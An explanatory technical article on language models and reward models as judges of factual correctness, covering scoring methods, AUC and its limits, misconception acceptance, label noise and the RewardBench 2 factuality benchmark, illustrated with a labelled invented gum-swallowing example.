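# Language models as judges of factuality: AUC, calibration and the acceptance of plausible misconceptions

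## What a language-model judge of factuality is and how it scores an answer

A language-model judge of factuality is a language model or reward model that scores an answer to a question or gives a verdict on whether it is correct. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A reward model is usually a language model whose developers have replaced the output layer that predicts tokens with one that produces a single number for how good an answer is. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, and it can also be the judge.

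Researchers began using language models as judges because older automatic measures score a text by its word overlap with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, gives BLEU and ROUGE as examples. Such measures do badly on open-ended questions, where two correct answers may share hardly any words. People can tell when differently worded answers are both correct, but they are slow and expensive.

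The survey represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J receives one or more candidate answers C and returns a result R. The judge normally also gets the question and an instruction, often with a rubric that describes each grade. It may also get a known correct answer, a source document or search results. Judging is reference-free when the judge has only the question and the answer. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a choice of the best one. A judge that also writes out what is wrong with an answer is called a critic.

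Judges of this kind have four main uses. The most familiar is grading benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers to SimpleQA and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers to AA-Omniscience, two sets of factual questions. A second use is best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. Judges also supply the reward in training. The same paper used the SimpleQA grading template for this, with a reward of 1 when the judge returned "correct" and 0 otherwise, and warned that a weaker judge may pass long wrong answers and so mislead the model in training. Finally, a judge can help a person decide about an answer that she could not reliably check alone, which is one of several approaches called scalable oversight.

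The effect of a judge's mistake depends on how the judge is used. In a benchmark, the mistake shifts a published figure. In best-of-N selection, it gives a user a wrong answer. In training, it teaches the generator to produce more of whatever earned the reward.

### Truth, support and preference

People use "factual" for at least three targets, and a judge that does well on one of them can do badly on the next.

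The first is truth about the world. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the Anthropic paper behind the best-known way of getting a score, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an answer is correct by "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". For most trivia, what is true and what humans accept are the same, but they differ when many humans accept something false.

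A judge may also be asked whether a given document supports a claim. This differs from asking whether the claim is true, because the document can be wrong or can fail to support a claim that is true. *VetScore* (2026) checks long veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite. Human annotators found that the excerpts left almost half of the claims unverified. Some open-weight judge models (models whose weights anyone can download) called only around 20% unverified, while Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest to the human distribution.

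Most reward models are trained to predict human preferences, and *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes them as proxies for those preferences. Someone comparing two answers may prefer the correct one, but may also prefer the one that is clearer, longer or more confident. If they don't know the fact in question, they have little else to judge by.

Judges in benchmarks usually check whether an answer agrees with an answer key, rather than whether it is true. *TruthRL* (2025), for example, instructs its judge to take the listed answer as always correct. Comparing an answer with a key is much easier than knowing the fact, so judges do it better. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers with both the correct and the incorrect answer in its prompt, and on a sample of 235 it agreed with two human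 raters 90.2% and 86.0% of the time. Those figures don't measure how well GPT-4o would grade without the key.

### Misconceptions and invented details

The running example is the question "What happens if you swallow gum?", which Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) use in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* to illustrate how a false belief passes from one model to another. The answers and scores in the table are invented for illustration, and the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

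| Answer | Kind | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| "It passes through your digestive system and leaves your body." | plain true answer | 0.80 |
| "It most likely passes through without trouble, though a large amount might cause a blockage." | hedged true answer | 0.65 |
| "It stays in your body for years." | misconception | 0.85 |
| "An enzyme called gummase dissolves it in nine minutes." | invented detail | 0.30 |

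The last two answers are both false, and a benchmark would mark them the same way. The first kind of error, a misconception, is a false claim that people repeat widely, so it looks familiar to readers and to models trained on what people write. The other kind is a detail that the generator made up to fill a gap, such as the enzyme gummase, which doesn't exist and which hardly any text mentions. A judge that relies on familiarity will tend to reject the enzyme and accept the misconception, and the invented scores in this example follow that pattern.

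When the generator answers the same question again, invented details tend to vary, with a new enzyme or a new number each time, whereas a misconception can recur repeatedly in the same form. Any check that treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth will therefore catch inventions better than misconceptions.

The example also shows how the three targets differ. If the judge is given a page of household lore that repeats the old belief, the misconception is supported by that page, and some readers would prefer it for its directness, but it is still false.

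Guerra and colleagues put the distinction into the judge's instructions. Under their rubric, an answer that states a clear falsehood or a common misconception as fact should get the lowest of five grades, and a correct answer should not lose marks for being cautious or hedged. The rubric cannot specify which common beliefs are misconceptions, so a judge working without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training.

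### The probability of "True"

The first way to get a score skips the judge's written output and reads the probabilities underneath it. Kadavath and colleagues called the result P(True). They worked with language models of up to 52 billion parameters, so their findings are now history, but the procedure is still in use:

1. The model receives a question and produces an answer.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents that answer as a "proposed answer", offers the options (A) True and (B) False, and breaks off just before the choice.
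3. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to (A) as the continuation. That number is the score.

The tests covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and Python programming. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. But with no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were typically close to 0.5 and badly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual share of correct answers. Adding up to 20 examples mainly improved calibration and did less for the model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

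In a variant, the prompt listed five of the model's own sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. This improved the judgments markedly on short-answer tasks and less on long-answer ones. Another 2022 result is relevant whenever a model grades itself. Judges of all sizes were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

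Implementations have since diverged in small ways that matter. At the point of choice a model also puts some probability on tokens other than the two options. Say it puts 0.60 on "True", 0.15 on "False" and the rest elsewhere. The plain reading gives 0.60. The normalised reading divides by the two options together:

score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up all tokens that express each verdict before dividing. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, take the highest-scoring variant of "True" and of "False" and pass the difference between their scores through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compared the plain and normalised readings on true and false statements,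 using models of up to 14 billion parameters. In English, the AUC (the chance that a random true statement outscores a random false one) was 0.62 for the plain reading and 0.74 for the normalised one. When Yeom and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed only the language in which they asked for the verdict, calibration error moved by up to 0.04.

Some commercial models do not expose their probabilities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) works around this by sampling the verdict many times and using the fraction that are "True" as the estimate. If 16 of 20 samples are "True", the estimate is 0.80. A single sample gives only a yes or a no, so many answers get the same score, and *Auditing the Judge* therefore leaves the single verdict out of its main comparisons.

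*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested P(True) on recent models by having them grade their own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.71 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B reached 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. On medical exam questions, the small model was slightly ahead, 0.65 to 0.64, although it answered fewer than half as many correctly. P(True) was therefore only modestly informative, and being better at answering did not reliably make a model better at grading its own answers. These results depend on correctness labels from another judge, which compared each answer with the benchmark's key.

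### A rating in words or numbers

The second method asks the judge for a grade and uses the one it writes. With the SimpleQA template, the judge writes correct, incorrect or not attempted. Guerra and colleagues ask for only a whole number from 1 to 5. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric that grades agreement with the reference answer as 0 (none), 2 (partial) or 4 (exact). The metric runs two prompts that present the answer and the reference in different orders, divides each grade by 4 and averages the results, so grades of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

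Asking the judge to write its grade works with any model that can follow an instruction, including those that hide their probabilities, but the grades are coarse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested how this coarseness matters when the grade serves as a training reward. It compared a true-or-false verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 and kept everything else fixed. The rating produced fewer ties between answers in all eight settings. Fewer ties help because the training method learns from differences between the rewards for several answers to the same question, and it learns nothing if they all get the same grade. The models trained on the rating scored higher in 10 of 16 matched comparisons, and in seven of eight when the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the grades. The overall margin is modest, and finer grades seem to help mostly when the judge is good enough to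 use them.

A judge given a wide scale also may not use all of it. When *VetScore* had models rate the potential harm of veterinary claims, most gave a 4 more often than any other score and tended to avoid the highest score.

A rating of 4 out of 5 places an answer above a 3 and below a 5, but it doesn't mean the answer has an 80% probability of being correct, and judges differ in how they use the scale. Guerra and colleagues had four small open-weight models, all released in 2024, rate the same answers on the same rubric. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers therefore treat the ratings as ordered steps and estimate how severe each judge is and how sharply it separates better answers from worse.

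### A reward model trained on pairs

A reward model takes a question and an answer as input and outputs one number, r. Son and colleagues describe it as a classification head on a language model that returns a continuous score directly, so it needs less compute than a judge that has to generate text for every answer.

The number gets its meaning from comparisons. Annotators see two answers, A and B, to the same question and choose one. The model scores each answer separately, and training assumes that

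P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 0.8 gives 0.69, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. For each pair, training lowers the loss −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

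The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 by itself does not mean that an answer is true, or even more likely true than false. To use such scores to accept or reject answers, someone has to choose a cut-off using answers whose truth is known.

The formula also takes no account of why the annotators chose as they did, so what a reward model measures depends on the labels its developers collected. Suppose 69 out of 100 annotators prefer the misconception about gum, "It stays in your body for years", to the hedged true answer. The loss is then lowest when the misconception scores 0.8 higher, so training that works as intended produces a reward model that prefers the false answer. If the annotators had looked up the facts and always chosen the true answer, the same formula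 would have trained the model to score the true answer higher.

### A critique followed by a verdict

In the fourth method, the judge writes an explanation before it gives its verdict. In Son and colleagues' set-up, the model first analyses the answer, then writes a fixed marker that a program can find, followed by either a number from 1 to 5 or the letter of the better of two answers. If the format is wrong, the program retries up to three times. *TruthRL* prompts the judge for only an explanation "as short as possible" and a score of 0 or 1.

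A language model generates text in order, so its verdict depends on any analysis it writes first. A judge that has written "gum base resists digestion, but the gut still moves it along" has a better basis for its grade than one that must grade immediately. Son and colleagues note that writing feedback first tends to improve the judgments, and the feedback gives a human reader something to check. However, it takes more computation, and the judge can write a fluent critique in support of a wrong verdict. If the judge has learned the misconception, it will write a confident paragraph about why the true answer is mistaken.

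In 2024, Son and colleagues found that judges of this kind failed to detect and penalise false information and misrepresentations of Korean culture that people had inserted into answers. The study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the frontier, so its result is weak evidence of how large the problem is today. The more recent *VetScore* comparison suggests that judges vary widely, with some still far too lenient and at least one close to the human experts. However, it tested whether a document supports a statement, which is easier to judge than whether the statement is true.

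The methods can also be combined. For example, a program can read the probability of the verdict token after the judge writes a critique, which gives a finer score than the verdict alone.

### One answer, two answers, many answers

All of these methods can grade a single answer. Some can also compare two answers and choose the better one. Comparing seems easier, since it doesn't require a fixed standard for what a 4 means. Son and colleagues tested both tasks on Korean answers that human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 87.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and matched the human rating of a single answer 61.3% of the time, against 31% for guessing. However, the pairs left out the hard cases in the middle, because one answer always had a human rating above 3 and the other 2 or less. The ratings also covered overall quality, not just factual correctness.

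The order in which the answers appear affects the verdicts of many pairwise judges. The usual remedy, which Li and colleagues describe, is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and to record a tie if the two results disagree.

A judge can rank N answers in several ways. It can score each answer separately, which takes N calls, and a program then sorts the scores. It can compare every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice that if each pair is also judged in reverse order. For four answers, that is 6 or 12 comparisons. It can also see the whole list at once and choose from it. Separate scores always give a consistent order, apart from ties, but pairwise comparisons can form a cycle in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A counting rule then has to decide the ranking.

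Kapikiran and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among four sampled answers to each TruthfulQA question. The chosen answer was correct 73.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 picked from a list of all four, and 72.0% when it scored each answer separately and a program took the highest score. But the score from the list predicted whether the chosen answer was true little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51, against 0.65 for separate scores. This is to be expected, because a comparison measures how far the best answer stands out from the others, and an answer can stand out even when all four are false. Adding a "none of the above" option and using its probability as a warning that the chosen answer might be false raised the AUC in 11 of 12 comparisons, across two models and three benchmarks.

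For the gum question, the misconception has the highest invented score, 0.85, followed by the plain true answer, the hedged answer and the enzyme answer. Best-of-four selection would therefore show the user the misconception, which scores 0.05 higher than the plain true answer.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

Many applications need to accept or reject each answer, so someone sets a threshold and the judge accepts every answer that scores at or above it. This gives four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer is true and whether the judge accepted it. *LUMOS* (2026) describes the same four outcomes for a model that checks proposed answers to multiple-choice questions.

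Yeom and colleagues offer a real case. Their judge, M-Prometheus-14B, rated answers from 1 to 5 with the correct answer in view, and they counted a 4 or a 5 as acceptance. They then had human reviewers rate a sample blind. On MMMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions, the judge accepted 66.0% of the answers, while the reviewers found 37.9% correct. The published rates and a sample of 306 answers imply these counts:

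| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is true (reviewer) | 112 | 4 | 116 |
| Answer is false (reviewer) | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The true acceptance rate, or sensitivity, is the share of true answers that the judge accepts, here 112/116, or 97%. The false acceptance rate, which equals one minus the specificity, is the share of false answers that the judge accepts, here 90/190, or 47%. Both rates are calculated along the rows of the table. A user who sees only accepted answers wants to know how many of those are true. That share is calculated down the column and is 112/202, or 55%. It depends on how many of the answers were true to begin with.

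A false acceptance rate of 47% can invalidate a study's findings. With this judge's labels, the gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions on MMMLU would have been 0.038. When Yeom and colleagues compared the chosen option with the answer key instead, the gap was 0.198. On two sets of free-text questions, the judge was stricter than the reviewers and accepted fewer answers than they did, by 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points. A judge's error rates depend on the kind of question and the threshold, so rates measured in one setting are a poor guide to another. The threshold used here was debatable, because the judge rejected answers it scored 3, and the reviewers marked 10 of the 13 they checked as correct.

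Raising the threshold can lower the false acceptance rate, but it can also lower the true acceptance rate. On the four gum answers, a threshold of 0.60 accepts both true answers and the misconception, so the true acceptance rate is 2/2 and the false acceptance rate is 1/2. A threshold of 0.70 rejects the hedged true answer but still accepts the misconception. A threshold of 0.82 accepts only the misconception.

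## What the AUC of a judge measures and what it hides

A judge's two acceptance rates depend on its threshold, so one judge can look better than another just because it has a more sensible threshold. Researchers usually avoid this problem by reporting the AUC (often written AUROC), which depends only on how a judge ranks the answers.

### Counting pairs and drawing the curve

Draw one true answer and one false answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge gives the true one the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

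AUC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ P(s_true = s_false)

A judge's AUC is 1 if it scores every true answer above every false one, 0 if it does the reverse, and 0.5 if its scores are random.

The gum question has two true answers and two false ones, so there are four pairs. In the table, 1 means the true answer has the higher score.

| | Misconception (0.85) | Invented detail (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain true answer (0.80) | 0 | 1 |
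| Hedged true answer (0.65) | 0 | 1 |

The AUC is 2/4, or 0.5, which is what random guessing would average. But this judge's errors are systematic, since it gets every pair with the invented enzyme right and every pair with the misconception wrong.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true acceptance rate (vertical) against the false acceptance rate (horizontal) as the threshold falls. For the gum answers, the judge accepts nothing at a threshold above 0.85, so the curve starts at (0, 0). At 0.85 the judge accepts the misconception, and the curve moves right to (0.5, 0). At 0.80 and 0.65 it accepts the two true answers, and the curve climbs to (0.5, 1). At 0.30 it accepts the enzyme answer, and the curve ends at (1, 1). The area under the curve is the right half of the square, which is again 0.5.

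The area under the curve always equals the share of true-false pairs in which the true answer scores higher, counting ties as half. At each step to the right, the judge accepts one more false answer, and the height of the curve is the share of true answers that outscored it. Averaging these heights over all the false answers gives the share of pairs. If a true and a false answer have the same score, the judge accepts both at once and the curve moves diagonally, which gives the pair half credit.

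### What an AUC leaves open

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves their order leaves it the same. Squaring the four gum scores gives 0.64, 0.42, 0.72 and 0.09, and the AUC is still 0.5. This makes the AUC convenient for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero, but it also means a high AUC is no evidence of calibration. A judge that gave every true answer 0.02 and every false answer 0.01 would have a perfect AUC, yet a threshold of 0.5 would reject every answer.

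The AUC also doesn't show where in the ranking a judge's mistakes fall. Suppose judge X scores 10% of the false answers above every true answer and the other 90% below every true answer. Judge Y scores 10% of the true answers below every false answer and the other 90% above every false answer. Both have an AUC of 0.90. With judge Y, a suitable threshold accepts 90% of the true answers and no false ones. With judge X, any threshold low enough to accept any true answer also accepts at least 10% of the false ones. If those are misconceptions, raising the threshold rejects every true answer before it rejects any of the misconceptions.

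The AUC also depends on which of the judge's outputs is used as the score. *Auditing the Judge* points out that for a judge that gives only a yes or a no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the true acceptance rate and one minus the false acceptance rate. The judge that accepted 97% of true answers and 47% of false ones in the MMMLU sample would therefore have an AUC of (0.97 + 0.53)/2 = 0.75 for its accept-or-reject decisions. *Auditing the Judge* also compared the verdict with the probability behind it on solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school problems, the AUC was 0.582 using the verdict and 0.873 using the probability of "YES". In five other runs, the gap was between about 0.15 and 0.23. Because the judge's knowledge was the same in both cases, an AUC from verdicts is not comparable with an AUC from probabilities.

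A judge's confidence score is not always more informative than its verdict alone. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each reported a median confidence of 0.95 both when they were right and when they were wrong.

### Many questions, or many answers to one question

Researchers usually compute an AUC over answers to many different questions, and this pooled figure can be high for a judge that cannot choose between two answers to the same question. Suppose the generator answers two questions ten times each:

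| | True answers | False answers | Score of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Question B | 1 | 9 | 0.2 |

In this example, a judge gives all ten answers to question A the same score and all ten answers to question B the same lower score. Nine of the answers to A are true, but only one of the answers to B is. The 10 true and 10 false answers make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the true answer comes from A and the false one from B, so the true answer scores higher. In 18, both answers come from the same question and tie, and each tie counts as half, which adds 9. In the last pair, the true answer comes from B and the false one from A, so the true answer scores lower. The pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, while the AUC within each question is 0.50, because the scores separate the easy question from the hard one but don't separate true from false answers to the same question.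 *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general rule:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions)

Here λ is the share of true–false pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUC between questions is 81/82, and the pooled AUC is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. The share shrinks quickly as a test set grows. With 100 questions, each with five true and five false answers, 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs are same-question pairs, so λ is 1%. Improving the judge from guessing to perfection within every question would then raise the pooled AUC by only 0.005. Many benchmarks have only one answer per question, so λ is zero and the pooled AUC never compares answers to the same question.

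A judge can get a high AUC from differences in problem difficulty alone. Bulut examined claims that a model's internal states early in its reasoning predict whether it will get a problem right. Published AUCs for these predictions range from 0.79 to 0.95. On 192,000 outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a detector of this kind that uses the first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when it compared outputs for the same problem. A follow-up check found a small signal within problems, mostly in three of them.

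Zhou and colleagues found a similar but less extreme pattern in a different score, the generator's certainty, computed from its next-token probabilities. They tested five models with four measures of certainty on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In all 20 combinations, certainty separated questions the model usually got right from questions it usually got wrong better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUC was close to chance on every measure. Both studies scored reasoning, and neither tested a separate judge of factual claims. The same arithmetic applies to such judges, but the size of the gap has to be measured for each one.

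Which figure matters depends on the use. A system that decides which answers to show across thousands of questions benefits from identifying the questions the generator tends to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many more responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Their method reached 79.54% accuracy, against 78.71% for a fixed 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same question, so the pooled figure is nearly irrelevant there.

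Even a perfect within-question AUC can still lead to a wrong answer, depending on how the scores are used. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five answers are the same wrong answer, each with a score of 1, and the fifth is correct with a score of 2. Picking the answer with the highest score gives the correct one, but adding up the scores for each distinct answer gives the wrong one, by 4 to 2.

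Pooled AUC can understate how well a reward model ranks answers to the same question. The training loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same question, so it doesn't penalise a model for scoring answers to one question higher than answers to another. Say a reward model scores a true answer 3 and a false one 2 on one question, and a true answer 1 and a false one 0 on another. The AUC within each question is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the false answer to the first question outscores the true answer to the second. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might discard a reward model that would be excellent at picking the best of several answers to a question.

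### A small group of misconceptions

An AUC is an average over the false answers as well as over the questions. If the false answers are of several kinds, the total is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the false answers. Suppose 5% of the false answers are misconceptions, and a true answer outscores a misconception only one time in five, so the AUC on them is 0.2. On all other false answers the AUC is 0.95. Then

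AUC = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.01 + 0.9025 = 0.9125

The judge's AUC of 0.91 looks good, and the judge does perform well on most false answers. But on misconceptions it is much worse than guessing, since it scores the misconception above the true answer four times in five. If it had handled misconceptions as well as other false answers, its AUC would have been 0.95. The failure lowers the AUC by less than 0.04, and ordinary differences between test sets can easily be larger than that.

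A kind of error that makes up 5% of the false answers can change the AUC by at most 0.05, however badly the judge does on it. The same judge would have an AUC of 0.575 on a test set where half the false answers were misconceptions. Both AUCs are correct, but to predict what users will experience, the test set needs a mix of false answers similar to the mix they encounter.

In practice, judges do differ this much between kinds of error. *HALLMARK* sorted its false citations by origin. The models caught 92% to 100% of those that people had designed to deceive a checker. Three models caught 73%, 72% and 66% of 90 false citations that a language model had written. A benchmark of only the designed deceptions would have made all of them look nearly perfect.

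A separate AUC for misconceptions would show how well a judge distinguishes them from true answers. But a random sample seldom contains enough misconceptions, so evaluators usually have to collect them on purpose. If a test set has 400 false answers and 5% are misconceptions, the separate AUC is based on only 20 false answers.

### RewardBench 2 and the choice of false answers

The best-documented case of this choice is the factuality part of a benchmark for reward models and other judges, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built in four steps:

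1. They took questions that people had put to chatbots, mostly from conversations not previously released.
2. Nine language models answered the questions, sometimes normally and sometimes under an added instruction to make subtle factual errors.
3. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones for each question.
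4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. Where it disagreed with GPT-4o, they discarded the question, which removed about 30%.

A judge gets a point when it gives the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing earns 25%.

The test was harder for reward models when the researchers drew the false answers only from normal responses than when they drew them from responses with errors made on request. One of the false answers about cricket may show why. It describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which no one who knows the game would believe. A model asked to insert an error writes something it would itself rate as false, and a judge with similar training may well detect it. The generator did not detect its natural errors, so the judge may be more likely to miss them too. Malik and colleagues report the difference in difficulty but did not test this explanation.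 Because natural errors alone would have left too few questions, the final set mixes 213 natural cases with 269 requested ones, so more than half of it is of the easier kind.

The table gives the percentage of questions that selected systems got right, next to their average over all six parts of the benchmark.

| System | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | 87.2 | 82.1 |
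| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 77.7 |

These results are from 2025, and all the general-purpose models in the table have since had successors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page now lists 188 evaluated systems and does not classify the benchmark as saturated. Newer results are not always comparable, because not everyone uses the same questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, uses 100 questions from each part to develop its method and tests on the rest.

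The average is a poor guide to factuality here too. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets. The version trained on Skywork had a higher average than the version trained on Tulu, 66.7 against 63.5, but a lower factuality score, 62.9 against 74.3.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is odd because the researchers kept only questions for which this model had picked the accurate answer, yet it got 73.3% of them right in the evaluation. During filtering, the model was asked for the most accurate answer, while in the evaluation it was asked for the best answer or for a separate rating of each. Separate ratings also produce many ties, which earn only part of a point. Whatever the cause, the same model did very differently on the same answers under two prompts, so the score describes the model together with its prompt.

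The labels could also be wrong where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both reproduce the same misconception. An answer that repeats it could enter the benchmark as the accurate one, and a better-informed judge would then score lower for rejecting it. Discarding cases where the two models disagree would not remove these errors.

Picking the best of four answers is also a stricter test than the within-question AUC. If a judge always scores the misconception highest, the true answer second, and two invented answers below them, the true answer scores above two of the three wrong ones. The within-question AUC is then 0.67, but the judge never picks the true answer. Best-of-four accuracy is closer to what a user of best-of-N selection experiences. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark average and best-of-N results.

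### When the labels share the judge's mistakes

Someone has to label the answers true or false before the AUC can be computed. Suppose the person labelling the gum answers also believes that gum stays in the body for years, and marks the misconception as true. Three answers are now labelled true, with scores of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.85, and one is labelled false, with a score of 0.30. The AUC rises from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the judge's scores are the same, because its worst mistake now counts as correct.

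Labelling errors that have nothing to do with the judge's scores are much less harmful. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect. Let a be the share of answers labelled true that really are true, and b the share of answers labelled false that really are false. If the errors are independent of the scores, their formula simplifies to

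measured AUC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82. The AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every judge, so the ranking stays the same as long as a + b is more than 1. Label errors that correlate with the scores have no common factor, and can raise one judge's AUC while lowering another's.

Santilli and colleagues looked for such errors in tests of uncertainty scores, which are meant to be low for correct answers and high for incorrect ones. They kept the answers the same and changed only the method that labelled them as correct or incorrect. The experiment covered seven labelling methods, four datasets, four models and eight ways of computing uncertainty. The ranking of the eight uncertainty scores changed with the labelling method.

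The main cause they identified was length. One common uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and since each is below 1, longer answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a labelling method based on word overlap, gives long answers lower marks even when they are correct. A long correct answer therefore gets a high uncertainty score and is mislabelled as incorrect, so the score appears to have detected an error. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, did about as well as methods designed to measure uncertainty when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but it came last when language-model judges supplied the labels.

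To find out which labels to trust, four people checked each of 450 answers against a reference answer. They agreed with one another with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with them almost as well, at 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE-L with a commonly used threshold of 0.5 had a kappa of 0. The models that wrote the answers were small and are now old, so the exact figures are outdated, but the derivation doesn't depend on them.

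The result favours judges as labellers. But Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model supplies both the labels and part of the score under test, its errors are likely to appear in both and inflate the AUC. Two different models can also share a misconception, as in the gum example. In the human check, raters used reference answers and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so the check doesn't cover judging without references.

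### Why a high AUC may not carry over to new data

Someone who uses a judge to filter answers usually has to set the threshold with data from another source. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested how well the AUC predicts accuracy in that situation. Opitz ran 11 automatic measures of whether a text is faithful to its source on nine datasets of summaries, dialogues and paraphrases. For each dataset, Opitz fitted a threshold on the other eight and counted the correct decisions.

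The average AUC was 73.9 out of 100, and the average accuracy was 64.0. The two measures needn't be equal, but they also ranked different systems first. A model called ANLI had the highest average AUC. Q², which generates and answers questions about the text, ranked third by average AUC but first by accuracy.

The worst cases were far from the average. On SummEval, a set of summaries, the measure FactCC had an AUC of 75.9 but an accuracy of 18.4%. Another measure had the same accuracy, and two more were within a percentage point of it. One would expect this if nearly all the summaries fell on the same side of the borrowed threshold and that side was wrong for most of them. FactCC's ordering of the summaries was still informative, but its scores had shifted, which does not affect the AUC.

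Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a poor measure look good. On a different set of summaries, the word-overlap measure BLEU had an accuracy of 89.8% but an AUC of 49.3, no better than chance. Three other measures also had an accuracy of exactly 89.8%. All four probably gave almost every text the same verdict, which was correct for about nine in ten texts.

When Opitz fitted the threshold on part of the same dataset, average accuracy rose to as much as 73.7, close to the AUC. So the AUC was too optimistic a forecast of accuracy only for people without labelled examples of their own. The measures in the study are older than today's judges, and most are not prompted language models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. But the cause still applies, because a current judge's scores can also shift between kinds of question without changing their order.

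### What to state alongside an AUC

A reported AUC should come with a description of the answers used to compute it, including which generators wrote them, whether the errors were natural or requested, how many false answers were misconceptions, and how difficult the questions were. It should also come with a separate AUC for the misconceptions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as judges in three domains and found that they accepted more of the true answers on easier problems, while their rate of rejecting false answers did not vary systematically with difficulty. A judge tested on easy questions may therefore look better than it would on hard ones. Excluding answers can also make a judge look better. *Auditing the Judge* lists, for every run, how many answers it dropped because the generator ran out of tokens, and what the error rate would have been had it counted them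 as wrong.

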